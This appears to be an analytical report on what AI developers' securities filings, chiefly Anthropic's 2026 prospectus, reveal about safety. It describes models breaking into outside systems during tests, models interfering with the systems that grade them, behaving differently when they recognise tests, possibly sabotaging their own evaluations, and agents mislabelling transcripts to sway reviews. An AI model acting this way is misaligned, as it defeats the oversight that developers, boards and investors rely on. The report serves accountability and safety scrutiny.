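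These reasons probably explain most of the missing incidents, but each has limits. One incident may be too small to matter to investors, but a hundred settlements of $20 million would cost $2 billion, and investors might want to know about the total. An incident that costs little can also expose a weakness that could cost much more later. If hackers can talk a support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts, the same flaw might let them talk another AI agent into sending them money. Under the test in *Basic v. Levinson*, a company should therefore consider what an incident reveals about future losses as well as what it cost. The studies don't show whether companies did this, because they record the harm and not what the company learned from it.

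If companies may leave out incidents because investors have already read about them, filings are most valuable for incidents that have not been reported elsewhere. The studies contain no evidence on those, so a company that told investors about every serious unreported failure could look the same in both datasets as one that hid them all.

Investors therefore can't use a filing to count how often a company's AI has failed, or to compare that company with a rival. A filing may warn in general terms about problems the company hasn't had, and may omit incidents that occurred.

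Better evidence may come from reports that companies must make to governments. As Saeri and colleagues note, California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, and the European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. California doesn't publish the reports it receives. If regulators shared these reports with researchers, the researchers could check whether failures that companies reported privately later appeared in their public filings.

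## What Anthropic's prospectus lets a reader check

Anthropic's prospectus contains far more about AI failures than most of the filings in those studies. It describes the four break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. By Chincholikar and Chawla's standard, that would count as describing the incident itself, which companies did in only 4 of 307 cases. But investors also need to know whether such statements are true and complete, and some are much easier to check than others.

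### What the risk section contains

Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages (28%), according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's fill about 38 of the 277 pages (14%) that Wang and Soni count in the main body of its prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* puts Anthropic's section at more than 70,000 words, which would take almost five hours to read at 250 words a minute.

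But page counts are a poor measure of what a company discloses about safety, because many of these pages cover ordinary business risks, such as Anthropic's dependence on chips made in Taiwan and on cloud providers that also compete with it. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

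The passages on AI itself are blunter. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also wrote that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to build chemical or biological weapons. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development are "not yet fully understood".

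The prospectus warns of several risks in using Claude to build the next Claude. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. The company also says its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" because models have become better at hiding their aims. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company also disclosed that models, including its own, have tried to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them.

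Anthropic also makes claims in its own favor. In a letter at the front of the prospectus, quoted by Gadinis, the founders say the company held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors".

### Who can check six of the statements

| Statement in the prospectus | Who can check it | What would still be unknown |
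|---|---|---|
| People have got around Anthropic's safeguards | Outsiders, now | How often they succeed |
| Anthropic held back its most capable model | Outsiders, now | How much revenue it gave up |
| Monitoring does not cover every deployment | Insiders only | Whether monitoring catches subtle misbehavior |
| Models that broke into outside systems did not try to evade oversight | Insiders only | Whether the models hid anything from investigators |
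| Models' awareness of tests limits what the tests can show | Nobody yet, as to how much | How far good results overstate safety |
| Advanced AI could pose existential risks | Nobody yet | How likely this is |

Anyone with a Claude account can try to trick the model into breaking its rules, and security researchers do this routinely. But a researcher who gets past a filter three times in a thousand attempts has measured only how well those particular tricks work, not how often real attackers succeed. The prospectus also cites a real case. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 targets, and that a few of the attempts succeeded.

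Outsiders can also confirm that Anthropic held back a model. Gadinis points to Mythos, which the company withheld in the spring of 2026 and then released selectively. But outsiders cannot confirm the reason, because a shortage of computing power could also delay a launch, and only Anthropic knows what sales it expected to lose.

The admission about monitoring covers both Anthropic's own use of its models and its customers' use. Anthropic's staff could check it by listing every place where Claude runs and marking the ones they monitor. Without that list, an investor can't tell whether Anthropic monitors 99% of use or 60%, because the admission would be true either way.

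The coverage can also change after investors have bought their shares. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to help spot cyberattacks. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that, days after the listing, Anthropic began to let business customers store this data themselves. Anthropic's software still scans the stored data from time to time. If it finds signs of an attack, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't open the data to see what happened.

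Anthropic gives unusual detail about the break-ins. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, and the sessions lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In one session, an early model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said its investigation found no evidence that the models had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals of their own or tried to avoid oversight. This finding is the most reassuring part of the account, but also the hardest to check, because only someone with the full logs could repeat the investigation. The outside testing partner and the affected organizations know some of what happened, but Anthropic did not name the organizations.

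In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and even insiders can't determine how much this matters. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and misbehaves in 0.1% of those and 2% of the rest. Staff would measure a misbehavior rate of 0.29%. If the model behaved in real use as it does in tests it doesn't recognize, the true rate would be 2%, about seven times as high. Staff could correct for this if they knew which tests the model had recognized, but a model that conceals its aims might also conceal when it recognizes a test.

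IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex, to work on the systems that evaluated those same models. This would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own evaluation.

Finally, no test today can show whether a future system will threaten humanity. Anthropic wrote only that people inside and outside the company have raised the concern. Investors can easily confirm that, but the statement includes no estimate of how likely the threat is.

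### What is missing

According to Wang and Soni, the September draft gave no figure for safety spending and described the returns on it as unclear. The closest public figure is the share of research computing that went to safety in a sample week in July, which was about 6%.

Investors can't turn this percentage into dollars without knowing how much of the company's computing goes to research. If Anthropic spends $10 billion on computing in a year, 6% of research computing is $300 million if research uses half of the total, but $120 million if it uses a fifth. The percentage also leaves out researchers' salaries and presumably the computing Anthropic uses to monitor customers. And it may include work with a commercial purpose, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

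Anthropic can put amounts on some of its other efforts, such as the $200 million it committed to work with governments on studying AI's effects on the economy and society, according to Hindustan Times. It also said in the draft that it must divide limited funds between computing, staff and safety, which readers can compare with the accounts. At the end of June, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. Its contractual obligations came to $895.4 billion, so its funds are limited in the sense that it has promised to spend far more than it has.

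Anthropic did not provide that last number until November 2. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that the table of obligations was blank in the first confidential draft, the five amendments to it and the public filing of October 26. Readers had noticed the omission because the table was there but empty. A prospectus has no standard table for safety, so readers see no blank when a company omits a failure rate or the share of deployments that are monitored.

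SEC rules also limit the age of financial figures. Anthropic's accounts for the period to June 30 would have become too old to use on November 13. No similar rule covers safety tests. Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models in its draft, so a test result can be for a model that most customers have stopped using.

### The contrast with SpaceX

In its prospectus, filed in June 2026, SpaceX presents looser restrictions on xAI's Grok as a benefit to users, whereas Anthropic presents restrictions on its models as a reason to buy its shares. Grok has a "Spicy" mode for making images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice conversations. According to Gadinis, SpaceX described these modes as "intended to provide users with greater flexibility and control".

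Gadinis attributes the difference to how the two companies make money. xAI relies heavily on advertising inside conversations, so it earns more when people keep talking, and a less restrained chatbot tends to hold their attention. Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of advertising and sells mostly to businesses that want predictable software, including banks, insurers and drugmakers.

An outsider can easily confirm that Grok's modes exist and see what they produce. But SpaceX's sentence describes the modes' purpose and makes no claim about how often they cause harm, so an investor can test little of it. A critic also picked that one sentence out of a long document, and SpaceX has to warn investors about rockets and satellites as well as a chatbot. The gap between 93 pages and 38 therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's AI is more dangerous or that Anthropic is more honest.

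### Candor, legal protection or advertising

Gadinis credits Anthropic with candor, at least about its rules and its decisions on particular models. The best evidence is that Anthropic disclosed details such as the password and the personal data. A company that wanted only to protect itself could have left these out and warned that "our tests may affect third parties." Anthropic's risk section was also longer in the public filing than in the draft, where it ran to about 80 pages.

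But that growth may not have been voluntary. National Law Review explains that SEC staff often ask companies to expand their discussion of risks while a draft is confidential, though companies also make changes for their own reasons. Readers will be able to see which warnings the staff asked for once the SEC publishes its comment letters. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, credited the rules more than the company, telling Boston 25 News that a US listing requires a company to set out its risks very clearly.

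Others stress that risk factors give a company legal protection. The website The State of AI describes them as statements for which managers are liable, made to people deciding whether to buy the shares. Anthropic's wording is well suited to defending against lawsuits, because the company writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be" circumvented, rather than presenting a known failure as only a possibility.

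The breadth of the list also suggests that lawyers tried to leave nothing out. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic warns that the public might come to see Claude as sentient and treats accusations of "digital slavery" as a commercial risk. But a desire for legal protection can't fully explain the founders' letter, because a boast about restraint gives shareholders another statement to sue over if it proves false.

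The idea that the warnings are advertising combines two claims. The first is that a product dangerous enough to threaten humanity must be very capable, and Anthropic tells investors that AI will change the economy more than electricity or the internet did. The second is that caution attracts customers. Boston 25 News describes AI's enormous risk and potential as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and notes that the company courts businesses by emphasizing safety. The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk has been a cheap way for Anthropic to stand out from its rivals. Anthropic's reputation for safety has also helped with recruitment, and was the reason Jacob Coxon, a former researcher there, joined the company.

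Anthropic more or less agrees about the customers, writing in its draft prospectus that building trustworthy AI is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it". But when it announced in June that it would keep customers' data for 30 days, it acknowledged that the policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success". Customers did complain, and OpenAI was offering eligible customers a version that kept no data. Businesses may be less willing to accept a supplier's caution when it affects them. Nobody seems to have measured whether warnings of catastrophe increase sales, and a bank's lawyers seem more likely to be worried than impressed by a warning that insurers may be unable to cover an accident.

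These explanations can all be true of the same disclosure. Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training its next model for more than a month to protect it better against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The disclosure was candid, because investors who want fast growth might not like the pause. It was also probably material, since Anthropic warned that such pauses could delay revenue, and it is good publicity for a company that markets itself as cautious.

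On balance, legal protection best explains the length of the risk section, and advertising best explains the founders' letter. The account of the break-ins is the strongest evidence of candor. But leaving out known incidents could have made Anthropic's general warnings misleading, so a careful lawyer might have insisted on much of the same detail. Investors don't need to know Anthropic's motives to use a statement they can check. Motives matter more when investors have to take the company's word, as they do for its judgement that a model is safe enough to release.

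### Whether the filing commits Anthropic to anything

One criticism is that Anthropic admits a lot in the prospectus but promises little. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators but will not slow down alone, because it wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic describes deciding whether a model is safe enough to release as a judgement call, and it does not guarantee that it will judge correctly. It can also change its policies, as it did with its data retention policy after about five months.

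Anthropic's defenders can reasonably answer that a prospectus exists to describe a company and its risks. A fixed promise, such as running a particular test before every release, could become useless or even harmful once models learned to recognize that test. The training pause also shows that Anthropic will sometimes pause training voluntarily, at least to improve security. If the company had known that its models tried to evade oversight during the break-ins, its statement that they had not could be grounds for a lawsuit.

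This answer is more useful for past events than for future conduct. A shareholder who buys because Anthropic once held back a dangerous model has no assurance that the company will hold back the next one. The shareholder also could not force it to, because the founders control most votes on ordinary matters.

### Whether it understates the danger

thezvi also argues that Anthropic plays down the danger. In this reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal business. It even understates how much it is willing to give up for safety.

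Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "concerns have been raised" about existential risk, but did not say whether its managers share them. Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who read only the prospectus would probably guess a far lower number.

The company could reply that Amodei's figure is a personal estimate about AI in general, and that there is no accepted method for making such an estimate. A number in a prospectus might suggest more precision than anyone has. Some of the warnings about alignment are also unusual. Few companies tell investors that their product has tried to interfere with its own safety checks, or that the company may become less able to tell whether the product is safe.

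Still, the prospectus could have included Amodei's estimate, labelled as an opinion, along with other researchers' reasons for putting the risk far lower. Readers would then have known how seriously the person running the company takes the danger.

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, has a different objection, which would apply even if every warning were complete. He told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Both points appear in the filing. According to thezvi, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its models build better models, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic also warns that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". Investors can see this conflict by reading the filing, but to judge how dangerous it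 is, they would need to know how well Anthropic can detect those flaws.

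## Whether companies know how safe their own systems are

Investors can't learn from a filing what the company itself doesn't know. If a developer wrongly states that its models pose little risk, its managers may be knowingly misleading investors. They may also have misled the board, whose members then signed the filing in good faith. Or everyone may be honest, and the statement is wrong because the company's tests measure danger badly. Investors would read the same statement in each case, but the remedies differ, because the threat of a lawsuit can deter managers from lying but can't make the tests more accurate.

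### From a test to a filing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes how the company reviews and reports its own safety findings. Under the policy, Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may train or release. Afterward they send the report and the staff's comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent trust that will elect most of the directors. The public gets a version with some passages removed.

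| Step | Who controls it | What investors may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing dangers and tests | Anthropic's experts | Dangers that nobody thought to test |
| Setting thresholds | Chief executive and scaling officer, with board approval | Findings that would have crossed an earlier threshold |
| Rating the risk | Experts, then the chief executive and scaling officer | Doubts and disagreements |
| Informing the board | Chief executive and scaling officer | Directors' objections before the decision |
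| Publishing the report | Anthropic | Incidents that the company redacts |
| Writing the securities filing | Managers, lawyers and underwriters | Most of the remaining detail |

Experts can report only on the dangers they examine, so the choice of dangers matters. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) finds it odd that the core threats don't include cyberattacks, but accepts there is a case for leaving them out because they may not be catastrophic on their own.

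Anthropic also sets the thresholds at which its models need stronger safeguards. In May 2026, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new version better tracked the danger (Anthropic, 2026). The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people make such weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic now says that its models may give significant help to relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold, so they might have met the old one. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes loosen a rule, since otherwise they could never risk adopting a strict one, but wants a much higher bar for loosening rules when a model is close to the limit.

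Even a fixed threshold can leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress, if AI itself plausibly caused much of the speedup. In the company's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make algorithms three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). To apply the test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

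The experts then have to summarize their findings. The August report is 186 pages long, but it summarizes the risk from misalignment as just "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported the earlier rating, but that it had raised the risk level because it was less certain. Senior people at the company had argued for each rating. Directors could learn of such a dispute from staff comments, but investors learned of it only because Anthropic published Claude's review of the draft.

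Ratings in words also make it hard to combine risks. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could make a catastrophe more likely, such as sabotaging safety research. If a director took "very low" to mean a 0.5% chance for each, and the eight were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 4%. Anthropic's overall rating is also in words.

A summary can accidentally overstate how well a safeguard has been tested. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* on its Mythos Preview model. Three days later, the company clarified that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tested only one key component of its monitoring system. A director who had read only the first version might have thought the monitoring was much better tested than it was.

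Companies working to a deadline have to choose between fresh information and careful work. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It published its August 2026 report even though it agreed with criticisms in Claude's review and said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

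Career incentives are harder to document. An analyst who finds a serious problem may have to tell colleagues whose shares and promotions depend on a launch. Sharma imagines a safety team that wants more testing, a sales team that wants the release, and a finance chief who sees a shortfall in the quarter's revenue. Anthropic's chief executive both approves the risk report and answers for the company's financial results. An analyst who changes "serious" to "notable" under this pressure may leave no record for others to find. Sharma proposes that companies record, before the release, who overrides a safety decision and why.

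Anthropic's directors usually receive the risk report after the chief executive and the scaling officer have approved it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. Otherwise, directors who disagree have to reverse a decision managers have already made.

At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, so they can tell what the public version leaves out. Investors can see that something was redacted and usually get a brief reason. In August, Anthropic redacted an entire incident that Claude, in its review, ranked among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models are aligned. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published a less detailed account.

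Information can also change while investors are deciding whether to buy. On the eve of Anthropic's listing, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had activated part of its scaling policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). By then, the prospectus had been public for more than three weeks.

### Meta's research on children

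Meta employees have twice accused the company of hiding its own research findings. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, then called Facebook, told the SEC in 2021 that it had misled investors about harms its researchers had documented. Mark Zuckerberg denied that the company put profit ahead of safety.

In September 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that two current and two former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on children's safety, much of it in virtual reality. The employees said Meta had changed its rules for sensitive research about six weeks after reports based on Haugen's documents appeared. Under the new rules, they said, researchers could involve lawyers, so that legal privilege might protect their communications, or write up their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Meta said the employees had combined a few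 examples to fit a false narrative. It said its virtual reality division had had nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, approved since the start of 2022.

Meta's figure shows that it allowed the research, but not what happened to the unfavorable results. The employees' documents don't show whether managers meant to mislead anyone. The dispute was about social media and virtual reality, but a developer could handle a worrying test result from an AI model the same way. If researchers had already removed the plainest wording from their report, the lawyers who write the risk factors might never see it.

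### What OpenAI's board knew

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. One of them, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

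Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that a joint safety board run with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the board had approved only one. She could catch the error because the approvals were recorded in writing. If Altman had only said that testing was going well, she would have had no specific records to request.

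OpenAI disputes that safety was the reason for Altman's dismissal. Bret Taylor, who later chaired the board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or statements to investors. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full report.

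The two accounts are partly about different questions. The law firm's conclusion about why directors dismissed Altman doesn't establish whether everything he had told them about safety was accurate. OpenAI had no public shareholders at the time, but investors in a listed company rely on directors who are in much the same position. Anthropic's rule that the board must receive the full risk report and the staff's comments makes it harder for managers to mislead directors, as long as the report includes the experts' findings.

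### What Anthropic found late

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that did not know what its own models had done. Its models broke into real-world systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on July 30, but by October the company's prospectus described four. The earliest had happened in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the cause was a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet.

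Neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the three incidents when they happened, and neither did the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement. Anthropic began to look only after OpenAI announced on July 21 that OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face. Staff started the review on July 23 and had identified all three by the next day.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that the models had entered outside systems in 6 of them, or about one in 23,500. Spot checks would probably have missed all six, because staff who read 10,000 runs chosen at random would have had only about a 36% chance of reading at least one of them. A targeted search found them within a day or so, but the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months before anyone looked for it.

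Anthropic argues that its models are safe partly because monitoring would catch serious misbehavior. thezvi objects that the company failed to notice real break-ins until a rival's announcement prompted it to search. Anthropic can fairly reply that the break-ins happened during tests run without the safeguards and monitoring it uses for released models. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about how well Anthropic supervised its own tests than about how well it monitors customers.

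A company can report an incident accurately and still misjudge what it reveals about its models. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticized the company for telling Congress much the same thing in a letter it later walked back. In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating, citing incidents in cybersecurity tests as the reason. OpenAI also changed its mind. It first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security breach, but later concluded that the attack was part of a wider pattern of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks, according to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026).

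In a longer failure, filters meant to stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so the exchanges never reached the people who review suspicious use.

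Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The gap was open at the time, and the experts had not considered those platforms. In August the company corrected the rating to "low". It found no clearly concerning misuse but acknowledged that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

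Anthropic reported both failures itself, so concealment probably does not explain why they were found late. But neither investors who read the February rating nor the experts who wrote it could have known it was wrong. An honest error like this can become a misleading statement if managers discover it and do not correct it. Investors therefore need to know both when a problem happened and when the company learned of it.

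### When tests stop measuring improvement

A test saturates when models score so well that it can no longer show which is better. If one model gets 98 out of 100 questions right and its successor gets 99, the successor may be slightly or vastly more capable. In February, Anthropic expected to need new ways to assess automated research as its current methods saturated. By August, its clearest tests no longer registered gains in capability. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI.

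When tests can't settle a question, staff have to use their judgement. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out had become harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A later review by the evaluator METR, *Review of “Risks from automated R&amp;D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found that this section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

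A model can also look stronger on one measure than on another. Anthropic's August report describes an unreleased system, Model 2, that scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index, with a wide margin of error. thezvi estimates that this is about a month's progress. But on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have built Model 2 for internal work without giving it many general skills. If so, a director who saw only the general index would underestimate how well the model does the work most relevant to automated research.

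Poor testing can also make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. The company thought the risk of seriously underestimating a model's abilities was low.

A company can learn less from even a well-designed test if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In the August report, Anthropic says its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, but argues that this only partly undermines its evidence. thezvi thinks the problem is much worse if a model is dangerous, because that model has the most reason to behave well when it recognizes a test.

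A company's staff can't tell how much to trust a passed alignment test unless they know how often models recognize that they are being tested. Suppose staff initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model always passes their test, and a misaligned one passes 20% of the time when it doesn't recognize the test. If a misaligned model never recognizes the test, a pass should lower their estimate to about 2%. But if it recognizes the test 80% of the time and always passes when it does, it will pass 84% of the time overall, and a pass should lower their estimate only to about 8.5%.

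The models in Anthropic's break-ins made the opposite mistake and took real systems for parts of a test. The oldest of the three models eventually recognized that its target was real but carried on. Another correctly suspected that it was on the open internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

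Companies can rely less on tests by watching how models behave in ordinary work. thezvi considers an internal trial period valuable if staff monitor it properly. But, as in tests, a model may behave well only while it detects signs of monitoring, and companies increasingly use other AI models as monitors.

### AI in the reporting chain

AI now does some of the work at almost every step between a test and a risk report. Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its production systems. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractors' exchanges for harmful biological content. It also gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code so it could check the August report for omissions.

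People could not read all 133 million exchanges themselves, since at a minute each that would take one person about 1,100 years of full-time work. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to find weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the deliberate attempts. The finding of no clearly concerning misuse therefore depends on how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 failed to flag, which can't be determined from the 92 that people read.

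The reviews can be useful. Mythos 5 spent 24 minutes on the August draft and produced criticisms that Anthropic called fair, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also pointed out the conflict of interest in having a Claude model assess a report on Claude models. These criticisms are some evidence that the model did not simply defend the company, but much weaker evidence that a misaligned model would expose its own misalignment.

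In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, frontier models working as agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. If a model did this in a real safety review, the experts could report its results honestly and still mislead the board. In its scaling policy, Anthropic recognizes this danger and recommends that the industry adopt very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, because the models might have manipulated that evidence.

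Using several models to check one another helps only if their errors are independent. Three models that each miss one in ten problems would together miss one in 1,000 if their errors were independent, but still one in ten if they all missed the same problems.

A company could estimate how much its AI reviewers miss by planting known problems in the transcripts they review and counting how many the reviewers report, although a capable model might learn to spot the planted ones. Anthropic plans to test its auditing methods with adversarial exercises and tools that examine a model's internals.

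### What protects employees who speak up

Employees can sometimes correct a report that managers have softened, but doing so is risky. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He also said he was embarrassed by the provision, which the company dropped.

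Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Staff can report a suspected breach of the scaling policy anonymously, and can send the report to someone other than the scaling officer. The board gets quarterly updates on all these reports. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, but it does not have to tell the public.

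AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, pointed out that an earlier version of Anthropic's reporting policy covered only breaches of the scaling policy and was not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since added more reporting channels. But an employee who thinks the company set a threshold too loosely may still have no breach to report, because the company followed its own rule.

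The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars listed companies from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or a violation of SEC rules, even if they tell only a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act offers stronger remedies, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that only people who have reported to the SEC can get them. A whistleblower whose information leads to penalties above $1 million can also receive 10% to 30% of the money collected.

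These laws protect people who report that investors are being deceived, but they are less help to an engineer who believes a model is dangerous when the company has described the danger accurately. California's frontier AI law fills part of this gap by protecting employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

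That law does not cover everyone who might notice a problem. It may exclude ordinary software engineers and contractors at outside companies. Yet Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The access route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

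Legal protection for employees who report problems can't help when nobody has noticed a problem. According to Anthropic, no employee could have reported the break-ins between April and late July, because none of them knew the test machines were online.

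## Whether outside evaluators are independent enough

Outside evaluators could find problems that a developer's own staff miss and tell investors about problems the developer would prefer to keep quiet. Several developers gave them deeper access in 2026, but the developers chose which evaluators to admit and negotiated the terms. Investors need to know those terms to judge how much to trust a reassuring review.

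### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, what it may see, what it may publish, and who sets the criteria it applies.

The choice of evaluator can bias a review even if everyone is honest. Suppose five evaluators would put the chance of a serious accident at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. A company that knows their earlier work can invite the one it expects to give the lowest estimate. Investors then see an estimate of 1%, although the average of the five is 3%.

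An evaluator paid by the company has a reason to please it, and limits on access keep evaluators from finding problems. A company that can block publication can release only the favorable reviews, and investors can't tell a blocked review from one that never happened. A company that sets the criteria for its own evaluation can make them easy to meet.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet both requirements and still need the company's permission to do the evaluation.

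### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has the deepest access of Anthropic's evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

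Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists as customer data, privileged information and model architecture. METR may dispute a redaction in public without revealing the redacted text. If Anthropic keeps to those categories, METR could publish most of what an investor would want to know about safety.

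METR depends on Anthropic for access but not for money. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, according to Scripps News, though AI companies give it free use of their models. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it has acknowledged that criticizing a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

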